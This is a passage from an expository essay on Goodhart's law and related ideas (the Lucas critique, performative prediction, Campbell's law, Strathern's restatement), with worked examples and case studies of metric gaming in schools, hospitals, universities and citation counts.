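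Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, dispute the stability itself. They simulated an economy like that of the United States, in which the central bank's response to inflation changes from weak to strong around 1980. In the weak period, the bank eventually raises its interest rate by only 0.4 points for each extra point of inflation, so borrowing gets cheaper in real terms as inflation rises. The stronger response made the simulated economy less volatile. It also changed the coefficients of equations fitted to the data and made their random errors smaller.

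The usual stability tests assume that the errors are equally large before and after the change. Lubik and Surico found that when this assumption is false, the tests often miss real changes in the coefficients. Once they allowed for the fall in error size, the tests showed instability in both the simulated data and actual American data. The American result is the best evidence for the critique among these studies, but it is not conclusive, because a test that finds a break does not identify its cause. Economists still debate whether the economy became less volatile after the early 1980s because policy improved or because the shocks happened to be smaller.

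It seems that the early failures to find support for the critique are much weaker evidence against it than they first appeared, and that ordinary policy changes often alter the relations they rely on too little to matter. The critique is most relevant to large changes, such as a move to permanently higher inflation, the kind of policy Lucas was writing about.

### Modelling what stays fixed

Lucas's remedy is to estimate how θ depends on λ. In practice, the economist models what people want and what they can do, assumes that a new policy changes neither, and works out how people would behave under the new rule. Economists call the quantities they hold fixed in this way "deep" parameters. In the consumption example, the economist would keep the household's 90% and how it values future income, and recalculate its permanent income. In the inflation example, she would keep the sellers' willingness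 to produce more for a higher relative price, and recalculate what they expect and how they interpret a price rise.

A model can predict how people will respond to a new policy only if they understand the new rule. Lucas thought that no conceivable model could predict the response to a series of arbitrary, unannounced decisions, because nobody could know how people would interpret them. He granted that a government can fool people for a while, but saw no reason why the old equation would be accurate during that time. He concluded that policymakers must tell citizens their plans if they want to forecast how citizens will respond.

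The remedy may be open to the same criticism as the models it was meant to replace. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits this objection to Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon. If a government can change its rule, people presumably knew that it might, and their earlier behaviour already allowed for it. In Lucas's tax credit example, companies consider the chance of a credit even when none is in force. An economist who compares two rules as if each would last forever ignores these expectations.

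Deep parameters may also move. For example, sellers' willingness to shift production from one year to another depends partly on how well their goods keep, which a new kind of warehouse could change. *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* (2003), by Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer, treats stability as an empirical question and develops tests for small models of the kind that central banks use. In an earlier version, Estrella and Fuhrer presented evidence that some forward-looking models may be less stable than backward-looking models, which also fit the data better. One possible reason is that a wrong theory of expectations distorts the estimates of the supposedly deep parameters, which then shift whenever policy does, even in a model that claims to follow Lucas's advice.

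### Prediction rules as policies

A bank that fits a scoring model to past borrowers and applies it to new ones is in much the same position as Lucas's government, because the scoring rule is now a policy that may change how people behave. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennessy, 2024) mentions a case, described by Rajan, Seru and Vig in 2010, in which the lenders, rather than the borrowers, changed their behavior. As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they had less reason to gather information about borrowers beyond the standard data. Estimates based on earlier loans then understated the risk of default.

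Computer scientists have mostly studied people who change their own data. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Moritz Hardt and colleagues describe a game in which an institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who can then spend money or effort to change their data. The institution looks for the rule that will be most accurate after people have made these changes.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone whose true credit score is at least 600. A loan is worth £500 to an applicant, and for £10 she can raise her score by one point without becoming any more likely to repay. If the bank sets the cutoff at 600, everyone with a true score of 550 or more will reach it. If it sets the cutoff at 650, only people with a true score of at least 600 will find it worth paying to reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes. But an applicant whose true score is 600 must then spend £500,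 the loan's full value to her, to qualify.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a more general account in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They let the data depend on the model in any way at all, whether or not anyone is gaming it. Take an app that forecasts how long a drive will take. The more minutes it forecasts, the more drivers stay away, so that

actual time = 45 − 0.5 × forecast.

Before the app existed, the drive took 45 minutes. A forecast of 45 brings the actual time down to 22.5. If the developers retrain the app on that figure, the drive takes about 34 minutes, then 28 after the next round, and the forecasts eventually settle at 30, where they match the actual time. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining leads to a stable model only if people do not react too strongly. If drivers responded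 three times as much, with actual time = 75 − 1.5 × forecast, a forecast of 30 would still be correct, but retraining from any other starting forecast would move further from 30 with each round.

A stable model may be less accurate than a different model that leads people to behave more predictably. Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish stability from "performative optimality", which means having the smallest error after accounting for the model's own influence on the data.

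### A correction for known manipulation

Nearly fifty years after his remark about money, Goodhart co-wrote *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which applies Lucas's remedy to machine learning. In the paper, a statistician fits a linear model to unmanipulated data on one group of people and publishes the model. A second group then reports its own data, and everyone in it wants as high a prediction as possible. They can inflate what they report, at a cost the statistician knows, but this doesn't change the outcome she is trying to predict.

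Suppose the honest data give

prediction = 3 + 2x,

and that inflating x by an amount a costs 2a². Each person gains 2a in her prediction, so she picks the a that makes 2a − 2a² as large as possible, which is 0.5. Someone whose true x is 4 reports 4.5, and the model gives 12 when it should give 11. In general, with a slope of b and a cost of ca²/2, people inflate by b/c and the prediction is too high by b²/c. With several variables that are equally costly to inflate, the error is the sum of the squared slopes divided by c.

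Everyone inflates by the same amount, so the statistician can lower the intercept by 1 and publish 2 + 2x. The person who reports 4.5 now gets 11, as she should. The slope hasn't changed, so neither has her incentive to inflate. If she alone had been honest, she would have got 10, so she still gives up 0.5 to inflate her data. Everyone else does the same, and they all end up worse off than if everyone had been honest.

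The correction changes if the cost depends on the percentage by which people inflate, as may be more realistic for company accounts. People with a large x then inflate by more, and the statistician has to lower the slope. If b is the honest slope, the published slope s must satisfy

b = s + s²/c.

With b = 2 and c = 4.5, s is 1.5. People report a third more than the true value, so each prediction is 1.5 × 4/3 = 2 times the true value, which is correct. For some strongly negative slopes, the equation has no solution, so this correction cannot be used.

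Both corrections follow from one procedure. For each candidate set of coefficients, the statistician works out how the people in the old data would have altered their figures if they had faced that model. She then measures how well the model fits the altered figures, and chooses the coefficients that fit best. This puts Lucas's advice into a form that a computer can follow, holding people's aims and costs fixed while recalculating their behaviour for each model. Hennessy and Goodhart note that cross-validation, the usual check on a machine-learning model, would not reveal the problem. It tests the model on a held-back part of the old data, and nobody had altered any of those figures in response to the model.

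The analysis also gives a new reason to use ridge regression and model averaging. Statisticians often use ridge regression, which penalises large squared slopes, to stop a model from fitting noise. Smaller slopes also give people less reason to inflate their data. Because the statistician does not bear people's manipulation costs, she will penalise large slopes less than someone who cared about those costs would. Averaging two models also helps. If one model uses only income and the other only savings, each with a slope of 2, their average has two slopes of 1. The sum of the squared slopes falls from 4 to 2, which halves people's manipulation costs.

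These results rely heavily on the assumption that the difficulty of manipulation is known and the same for everyone. If it differs, a high figure may come from someone who deserves it or from someone who can inflate it easily, and changing the intercept won't separate the two. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik study this problem and conclude that a decision-maker should commit in advance to giving the data less weight than would look right once the data are in, because people then manipulate less and the data become more informative.

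Gamba and Hennesy find that the opposite can be better. In their model of credit scoring, each borrower either inflates a figure by a fixed amount or leaves it alone, and the private cost of inflating it varies between borrowers. Weak borrowers have the most to gain, since raising a low score cuts the interest rate by more than raising a high one. If the lender uses coefficients estimated from uninflated data and later re-estimates them, the intercept or the slope will have fallen, unless the figure had no bearing on repayment to begin with.

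Manipulation damages the lender's predictions because some borrowers inflate the figure and others don't. When the figure is only a weak guide to repayment, the lender should give it less weight than unmanipulated data suggest, as Frankel and Kartik would advise. When it is a strong guide, the lender may do best to give it more weight, so that every borrower finds it worth inflating. The lender can then subtract the same amount from each figure and predict as well as if manipulation were impossible.

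## Campbell's law: how indicators and the activities they monitor are corrupted

What most people call Campbell's law is two laws that Campbell stated in 1976. One is that the more people use a public statistic to make decisions, the less they can trust it. The other is that heavier use also distorts and corrupts the activity the statistic measures. A borrower who inflates a figure on a loan application does only the first kind of damage, because she makes the lender's prediction less accurate but is no less likely to repay.

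Goodhart's sentence does not include Campbell's claim that using an indicator can corrupt the activity it monitors. When the money-demand equation failed, the Bank of England lost a guide to policy, but Goodhart did not say that relying on the equation had harmed the economy. If Campbell is right, judging police by a statistic may make policing worse, and a city cannot undo that harm just by ceasing to believe the statistic.

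### Campbell's cases

Campbell begins with two counts in Chicago. The vote was protected by elaborate precautions against fraud, while the census had only a few that were easy to evade. Yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote totals, and Campbell thinks they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power. Until recently, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions, and for decades politicians had neglected the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each census. The census did miss many young black men, but Campbell does not blame that on political pressure. The example covers only the corruption of the indicator, since he does not discuss how electoral fraud affected the city's government.

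Campbell's police example shows both effects. Some cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that police solve. Suppose a department hears of 100 burglaries and solves 20. If officers leave 50 of the unsolved burglaries out of the records, the clearance rate rises from 20% to 40%. Outsiders can hardly check this because nobody else records complaints.

The harm to justice came through plea bargaining, in which a prisoner agrees to plead guilty in return for a lighter punishment. Jerome Skolnick, whose 1966 study Campbell draws on, found that a burglar caught in the act could get a shorter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries. The more he confessed to, the better the clearance rate looked and the less time he served. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. If so, the police had presumably stopped looking for the real burglars.

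In Texarkana, schools hired private contractors to give extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions in the final test. The scores no longer measured what the children knew, and the children spent lesson time memorising answers. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, which amounts to saying that the measure was the goal. Campbell thought that such tests could be good indicators as long as teachers were aiming at general competence.

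He had also heard rumours of subtler methods in similar programmes. Some staff were said to give the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look bigger. Others were said to teach only the pupils with the lowest scores, some of whom had just had a bad day and would do better next time whatever they were taught.

Soviet production targets could distort what factories made even when the reported figures were accurate. Before planners used them as targets, the weight, number and money value of a factory's products were all useful summaries of its output. When the target was weight, a nail factory would make only its largest nails, and when it was the number of items, only its smallest. When the target was money value, factories kept to a single product to avoid stopping to retool. As a result, the country could have too many of some goods and too few of others.

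Campbell's last case is the Vietnam War. Early American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably large, and nobody could verify them. The military replaced them with the "body count", which was meant to be cautious and verifiable because it covered only the bodies that the enemy left on the battlefield. But officers also used it to rate individual battalions, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself, sometimes in place of gaining territory. Guerrillas could be men or women of many ages, so it was easy to count dead civilians as enemies. Using the count to rate battalions made it a worse guide to the war and gave soldiers a new reason to kill.

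Campbell attributes Lieutenant William Calley's part in the My Lai massacre to pressure for a higher body count. He offers no evidence, and that pressure seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Campbell admits that his evidence is "predominantly anecdotal", though he takes it seriously. A larger problem is that he picked cases in which something had gone wrong. These cases show that both indicators and the activities they monitor can be corrupted, but testing his laws, under which corruption grows with use, requires comparing more use with less. The American cost-of-living index appears to be an exception, since he lists it among the indicators that seem relatively immune to distortion even though it was already a regular part of political decisions.

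### Altered tests in Chicago

Chicago's school system later provided a comparison of the kind Campbell lacked. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators who had tampered with their pupils' tests. They had every answer pupils gave from 1993 to 2000 on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics. Staff could easily cheat because the schools expected them to "clean" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones.

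Cheating should leave two traces. Scores should jump in the year of the cheating and fall back the year after, since the pupils have not learned anything extra. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain against the others on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class at 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next gets about 1.8, while a class at 0.5 in both years gets 0.5. The answers should also look odd. For example, several pupils may give the same run of answers, or a class may get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

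Suspicious answers and extreme swings in scores can each appear by chance. In most classrooms the two were nearly unrelated, but extreme swings became sharply more common where the answers were most suspicious. Jacob and Levitt used the pattern in ordinary classrooms to estimate how many of the suspicious ones would have had extreme swings without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. They estimated that staff cheated on at least one of the four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year, depending on the cutoffs.

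This is probably an underestimate. When Jacob and Levitt changed three consecutive answers to correct ones for a quarter of a class, their method detected the changes only 4% of the time. It rarely flagged honest teachers. When they simulated a good teacher who enabled half the class to answer six more questions correctly, the method flagged the teacher in 2% of cases.

In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt test their suspicions of cheating. A few weeks after the regular exam, students in over 100 classrooms took another version under conditions that ruled out cheating. In the classes that Jacob and Levitt most suspected, the average gain in reading since the previous year had been 28.8 points on the regular exam, against 14.3 for the whole city. On the retest, their average gain fell to 12.6. In other classes, which had made large gains without suspicious answers, the average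 gain went from 20.6 to 21.1. That difference is hard to explain except by cheating.

Before 1996, parents and teachers mainly used the scores to see how a child was getting on. That year, the new head of the school system began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and requiring pupils in some grades to pass the tests to move up. Cheating rose in low-achieving classes, where these rules mattered most. For a class one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Jacob and Levitt found no significant change in classes one standard deviation above average.

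This is good evidence that an indicator becomes more corrupt as more depends on it. It does not show that teaching got worse, since a teacher can teach well all year and still alter the answer sheets.

### Two tests in Texas

Scores can also mislead even when nobody alters the answer sheets. In the 1990s, Texas pupils made such large gains on the state exam, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the exam to graduate from high school, and the results affected the state's evaluations of teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton et al., 2000) compared these gains with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Only a sample of pupils takes the national test, and nothing depends on their scores.

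Klein and colleagues measured gains in standard deviations to put the two tests on the same scale. Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of fourth-graders (aged nine or ten) rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state exam, depending on the ethnic group. On the national test, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as in the rest of the country. The gap between black and white pupils had been shrinking on the state exam and growing slightly on the national test, and by 1998 it was about half as large on the state exam as on the national test.

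Their most likely explanation is coaching. The state published the questions after each exam and asked very similar ones the next year, so pupils who practised old papers could learn to answer particular types of question without becoming much better readers. Teachers in Texas said they spent much of their class time on this preparation, and those in low-scoring schools reported more of it. That would explain why the gap narrowed on only one of the tests.

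Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests, in science and mathematics, to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Individual pupils' scores on the state exam correlated moderately with their scores on these tests, at between 0.42 and 0.53. For school averages, the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.21, although the three other tests correlated strongly with each other. One would expect this if some schools coached far more than others, because coaching a whole school raises its average without much changing the order of the pupils within it. But the 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them.

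The two exams may also cover different skills. Texas may have taught the skills on its own exam well, although Klein and colleagues doubt that reading and mathematics can be so different in Texas. Some of the improvement was real, since the state's fourth-grade mathematics scores also rose more than the country's on the national test. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that another team at the same research organisation had recently celebrated the state's national results. The state exam greatly exaggerated how much pupils had learned, but there is no sign that they learned less than before, although neither test covered what they may have lost in other subjects.

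### Targets in English hospitals

Hospital targets show more clearly how the activity itself is corrupted, because some harm to patients is recorded. From 2001, the English National Health Service (NHS) gave each of its organisations an annual star rating that depended heavily on a few key targets. Managers of poorly rated organisations faced public shaming and could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe both the reported successes and the evidence of gaming.

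The successes were large. In 2002, 23% of emergency department patients spent more than four hours there, and by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list for planned hospital treatment had waited over a year. The share who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

Some of the figures were wrong. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. The altered records showed many ambulances arriving just before eight minutes and very few just after. For 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77% of patients surveyed recalled doing so.

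Other hospitals met their targets in ways that were bad for patients. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances free for new calls. One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

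In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the overall improvement was real because nobody had systematically audited the data, and they suspected the government preferred not to check.

Economists assessed England's waiting-time targets by comparing England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the same regime. Propper (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, concluded that the regime cut the proportion of people waiting, relative to Scotland. The estimates differed between published and unpublished data, but both showed a fall. The University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?*, a summary of the project, adds that shorter waits also fell, although the policy was aimed at long ones. This counts against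 the suspicion that hospitals merely made some patients wait longer so that others would not miss the target.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, used the same comparison to look for side effects and found that waiting times fell without any apparent decline in other aspects of patient care. Graham Cookson disagrees. His findings, summarised in the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, were that the targets reduced waiting but worsened other measures of quality, such as how many patients had to be readmitted. There is therefore good evidence that waits fell, but the side effects remain in dispute. Serious harm in one eye clinic could also fail to show up in a national average.

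Campbell wrote of distortion and corruption together, but the four-hour emergency target distorted doctors' decisions and patients were better off. Club Troppo's blog post *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes the abstract of a study by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, who estimated that the target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. The target also led doctors to give more intensive treatment and admit more people to expensive hospital beds. Mortality fell by 14%, and the evidence strongly suggested that this was because of the shorter waits rather than the extra admissions.

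### Why effort moves to the measured task

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model that helps to explain why targets work in some places and do harm in others. In a simplified version, a teacher spends *a* hours a week on material that a test covers and *b* hours on everything else, such as essays and experiments. The school's goal and its proxy are

G = v₁a + v₂b and M = a,

where v₁ and v₂ are the value to the school of an hour of each kind of teaching. The school pays a salary plus a bonus of *s* pounds for each unit of M. The teacher likes her work well enough to do some of both kinds without a bonus, but extra hours on one make her less willing to spend time on the other. Suppose that

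a = 15 + s and b = 15 − ks,

where k is the number of hours of other teaching that she gives up for each extra hour on the test.

Let k be a half, v₁ be £10 and v₂ be £30. Without a bonus, she spends 15 hours on tested material and 15 on the rest, and G is £600. With a bonus of £6, she spends 21 hours on tested material and 12 on the rest. The proxy rises by 40%, but G falls to £570, even though she works three more hours and the school pays her the bonus.

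An extra hour on tested material is worth v₁ to the school but costs it k hours of other teaching, each worth v₂. The best bonus is therefore

s = v₁ − kv₂.

If both kinds of teaching are worth £10 an hour, the best bonus is £5. If untested teaching is worth £20 instead, the best bonus is zero. At £30, the formula gives a negative bonus, which would reward low scores, so in practice the school should pay a flat salary. If scores depend partly on luck and the teacher dislikes risk, any bonus should be smaller.

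In the extreme case, the teacher does not mind which kind of teaching fills her hours, so even a tiny bonus for test scores will make her abandon everything that is not on the test. The argument for a flat salary assumes she is willing to teach without a bonus. If she would do nothing without one, weak incentives would produce very little teaching of either kind.

Differences in k may explain much of the mixed evidence from hospitals. In the eye clinic, new and follow-up patients needed the same doctors, so each extra new appointment displaced about one follow-up, and k was close to one. But when a hospital shortens long waits by running its operating theatres better, other patients may benefit too. If they do, k is negative, and the best incentive is stronger than v₁ alone would justify. The model describes how an activity can be distorted without anyone falsifying the indicator, which stays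 accurate.

### Outside evaluators and several indicators

Campbell thought that the problem would get worse as governments measured more, and wanted researchers to study how people had uncovered corruption in the past. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered what the contractors were doing. Under a later teaching contract in Seattle, the teachers' union acted as watchdog. Campbell proposed building such roles into social programmes, and studying how the census and the cost-of-living index had stayed relatively free of corruption.

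Campbell also wanted to reduce the pressure, so he argued that researchers should evaluate programmes but refuse to evaluate the individuals who run them or depend on them, partly because people will sabotage an evaluation that threatens their careers. He wanted researchers to collect the opinions of staff, clients and local observers as well. When these contradicted the numbers, he thought researchers should distrust the numbers until they understood why.

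The later studies support outside checks. Chicago's retest exposed cheating that had not shown up in the ordinary results, and the city began disciplinary action against several teachers and principals. Klein and colleagues recommend "audit testing", in which a state occasionally gives a different exam to see whether its gains are real. They also suggest judging schools by tests that outsiders give to a sample of pupils. For the NHS, Bevan and Hood propose proper audits of the data and unannounced visits, because a visitor can notice a queue of ambulances that does not appear in any waiting-time figure.

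Once people know how a check works, they can plan around it. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical test of past records would have identified him in 1988. If he had known about the test, they argue, he would probably have kept the number of deaths among his patients just below the level that triggered an inquiry. They therefore favour some uncertainty in monitoring, as with speed cameras, where drivers may know the location but not whether the camera is switched on.

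Manheim considers related methods, including secret measures, random ones and measures chosen only after people have done the work. But secrecy makes a system seem unfair and weakens trust, and people who do not know the measure in advance find it harder to learn what their employer wants.

Campbell also proposed using several indicators at once. If a school looks at essays as well as test scores, a teacher gains less by neglecting essays. Ridgway's doubt about this still applies, because people can shift their effort from what the indicators leave out to what they cover. Bevan and Hood similarly conclude from Holmström and Milgrom that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion.

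Hospitals gamed the NHS star ratings even though the ratings combined about 50 kinds of target. The ratings are an imperfect test of Campbell's idea because a few key targets counted for much more than the others. Still, Bevan and Hood cite a 2004 study by Kathy Rowan and colleagues that found no relation between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

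## Strathern's restatement: what happens when a measure becomes a target

Some hospitals gamed their star ratings by altering records or neglecting work that had no target. In Strathern's best-known example, a measure fails without such gaming. British universities award degrees in classes, which from highest to lowest are firsts, upper seconds (written "2.1"), lower seconds and thirds. Strathern observes that the more people expect a student to get a 2.1, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances". Even if every student works hard and deserves the grade, an employer who sees a 2.1 on every application can't use the grade to choose between applicants.

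### Hoskin's sentence and Strathern's

The remark about the 2.1 comes right after the famous sentence on page 308 of Strathern's paper. She credits the idea to Hoskin, whose chapter, published the year before, opens with the version about "a bad measure". Both call it Goodhart's law, but neither keeps Goodhart's cautious "will tend to". Unlike Hoskin's wording, Strathern's also implies that the measure was good to begin with.

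People often misquote the passage. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, for example, leaves out "2.1", which makes the claim seem to cover examination performance in general. The omission matters because a 2.1 is a threshold, which stops distinguishing between people once nearly everyone is above it, while a mark out of 100 can still distinguish between them.

The Cambridge scientist Michael McIntyre wrote on his website that Strathern had restated the law "more succinctly and more generally". McIntyre (2000) compares it with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, on the grounds that measuring a system usually disturbs it. The comparison leaves out the role of stakes, since cheating in Chicago rose with the stakes attached to the tests, not with the testing itself.

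Strathern also takes from Hoskin the claim that modern accountability began with the merging of what is and what ought to be. Cambridge developed formal examinations in the eighteenth century, and in 1792 someone there proposed marking every answer with a number so that examiners could declare one candidate the best. A mark of 60 records what a student did, but once a university can compare marks, it can also tell next year's students that they ought to get 60. Hoskin cites the philosopher David Hume, who had pointed out that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" alone.

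Hoskin distinguishes accountability from responsibility, which he associates with stewardship, the proper care of things entrusted to you. He also objects to the word "becomes" in the law, because he thinks measures of people were targets from the start. If he is right, examination marks never merely described students. The Chicago results suggest that the amount of pressure still matters, even if it was never zero.

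### Auditing the universities

By the 1990s, universities were themselves being examined. The Teaching Quality Assessment covered each department's procedures for teaching and examining, while the Research Assessment Exercise rated the research itself. About every four years, its panels of academics graded each department in their discipline, and the grades affected how much money the department's university received.

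According to Strathern (2000), in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, the panels relied mainly on a selection of each department's publications, but also considered its graduate students, its success in winning grants and how convincing its research policy sounded. A department was supposed to have a good "research culture". In her 1997 paper, Strathern compares judging departments on this to giving examination candidates marks for bringing their pencils.

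A department could do well in the exercise and still lose things the panels did not see. Strathern mentions its staff's accumulated experience, the help they gave each other, and research whose value might take several generations of scholars to appear. Meanwhile, a magazine for university managers approved of institutions that changed their policies to do better in the exercise.

Audit also uses up time. In *Missing the target*, a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Strathern objected to a proposed set of "useful indicators" of teaching and research. She wrote that such procedures "themselves generate activities", because universities would pour resources into meeting the targets. This time is lost even if every indicator is accurate, since an academic who spends a week preparing documents for an assessor has a week less for her students.

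Strathern thinks that academics under audit accept that they should be accountable but regard the indicators as artificial. This differs from surrogation, in which people forget that a measure is only a stand-in. An academic may know what a research grade leaves out and still plan her work around the grade, because her department needs the money it brings.

Strathern's account of what audit displaces is plausible, but it is an interpretation of university life. To show that audit made research worse, researchers would have to compare similar universities with and without audit.

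### Three meanings of "a good measure"

A measure can stop being good because it no longer ranks people, because it no longer tracks the goal, or because people no longer report it truthfully. Strathern's sentence is hard to test because it covers all three, though examples are easy to find for the same reason.

The 2.1 is an example of a measure losing its power to rank. A measure can also lose some of that power while everyone stays in the same order. New Statesman (2019) reports that a department at the University of Sheffield decided its normal procedures had failed its students, and raised all their marks. The weakest students gained nearly 40%, while the marks of the few who had done well barely changed. Such an increase might turn a 40 into a 55 and a 70 into a 71. The gap between the two students would shrink from 30 marks to 16, so an examiner's error of a few marks would matter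 about twice as much.

Strathern takes her example of a measure losing its connection with the goal from the organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas. In 1993 new rules made British local authorities publish 152 indicators of their services. The indicator for helping elderly people with their meals was the number of home helps. Some of those people might have preferred a freezer and a microwave, but buying them these would not have improved a council's figure. Even if every council counted its home helps honestly, the indicator would rank councils by the number they supplied rather than by how well they served the elderly.

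The English ambulance services that "corrected" their response times were reporting untruthfully. Bevan and Hood make a similar distinction when they say that a government relying on targets assumes both that a part can stand for the whole and that problems of measurement and gaming do not matter.

Whether a loss of ranking is a failure depends on the goal. If a university wants every student to master statistics, and they all do, the examination will stop ranking them because the teaching has worked. That is good for the university but bad for an employer with one vacancy, who wants to use the same degree to choose between candidates.

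### Degree classes since the 1990s

The share of British graduates with good degrees has risen a great deal. The table gives rounded figures for the United Kingdom in the mid-1990s and for England after that. The last two columns show the chance that two graduates picked at random fall on opposite sides of a given threshold. If a share p of graduates is above the threshold, that chance is 2p(1 − p).

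| Year | Firsts | Firsts and upper seconds | Chance that the 2.1 threshold separates two graduates | Chance that the first-class threshold does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | 7% | 47% | 50% | 13% |
| 2010–11 | 16% | 67% | 44% | 27% |
| 2020–21 | 38% | 84% | 27% | 47% |

Strathern was right about the 2.1. In the mid-1990s, it separated two graduates about half the time, which is the most any single threshold can do. By 2021, it separated them only about a quarter of the time. Over the same period, a first became much better at separating them, so employers can still sort applicants by degree class if they ask for a first. If firsts go on spreading, that threshold will fail too, though their share fell back to about 30% after the pandemic.

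The table cannot show whether graduates know more than they used to. The Office for Students, the regulator of English universities, says its task is to identify which increases probably come from "unjustifiable practices". It compares each year's results with what graduates would have achieved at 2010–11 rates, given their subjects, school qualifications and backgrounds. These factors explained almost none of the rise in firsts between 2010–11 and 2020–21, leaving about 22 percentage points unexplained.

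Some of the unexplained increase may be deserved, since the regulator's calculation does not account for students working harder after tuition fees tripled in 2012, or for better teaching. Many universities also marked more leniently in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. Still, it would be surprising if the share of students doing first-class work had more than doubled in ten years without any sign of it in their school results.

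Universities can also change degree results without changing anyone's marks. Most of the larger ones award their own degrees, and no national body sets a common standard as one does for school examinations. The higher-education website Wonkhe compared the published rules of more than 150 universities and found that they calculate degree classes in fundamentally different ways. Suppose a student averages 62 in her second year and 74 in her third. If both years count equally, her overall mark is 68, an upper second. If the third year counts for three quarters, her mark is 71, a first.

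Nottingham Trent University tightened its rules by requiring first-class marks in the majority of a student's work and ending examiners' discretion over borderline cases. According to Wonkhe, it reported a 7.1% reduction in firsts among its 2019 graduates, the first cohort fully under the new rules. These students may have differed from the previous year's, so the rules may not account for the whole reduction.

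New Statesman blames successive governments since Thatcher's for giving universities perverse incentives that have devalued their degrees. The incentive is real, because universities that compete for students gain from awarding them good degrees and also decide who gets one. But the national figures cannot separate the effect of this incentive from the effects of other changes in the period. They are much stronger evidence for Strathern's claim about ranking than for any claim that degrees no longer reflect learning.

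### The h-index

A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each, but she doesn't have 21 with at least 21. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the measure in 2005, and universities came to use it in hiring and promotion, which gave scientists a reason to want a high h-index.

In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021), Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner analysed millions of papers in four fields. They used scientific awards as a sign of a scientist's reputation among colleagues, and found that the correlation between awards and the h-index had fallen substantially. This is closer to the second meaning of Strathern's sentence, since scientists still have different scores, but the scores are less closely correlated with reputation.

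Koltun and Hafner connect the decline with changes in authorship. Every author gets full credit for a paper's citations, even if there are a thousand authors. Suppose one physicist has written 20 papers with the same 49 colleagues, and another has written ten papers alone. If each paper has 100 citations, their h-indexes are 20 and 10. Dividing each paper's citations equally among its authors leaves the first physicist with only two citations per paper, and the scores become 2 and 10. Koltun and Hafner found that a measure that divides citations this way, which they call h-frac, predicted awards better than the h-index.

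Their result shows a measure getting worse while people used it as a target, but that use may not have been the cause. Some scientists may have added their names to papers to raise their scores. But experiments in particle physics need hundreds of people, and author lists would have grown there even if nobody had invented the h-index. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare fields or countries that rely heavily on the h-index with others that don't. Measuring the correlation only among the most-cited scientists, rather than all scientists, would also weaken it for mathematical reasons, though this alone would not make it fall over time.

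### Davies's objection

Dan Davies, a British writer on economics and management, thinks Strathern's sentence is catchy but cannot be right. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he considers a vaccination programme whose target is fewer smallpox cases. The number of cases is still a good measure of how much smallpox there is after it becomes a target. He also points out that Goodhart was one of the international advisers on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so Goodhart can hardly have thought that targets ruin every measure.

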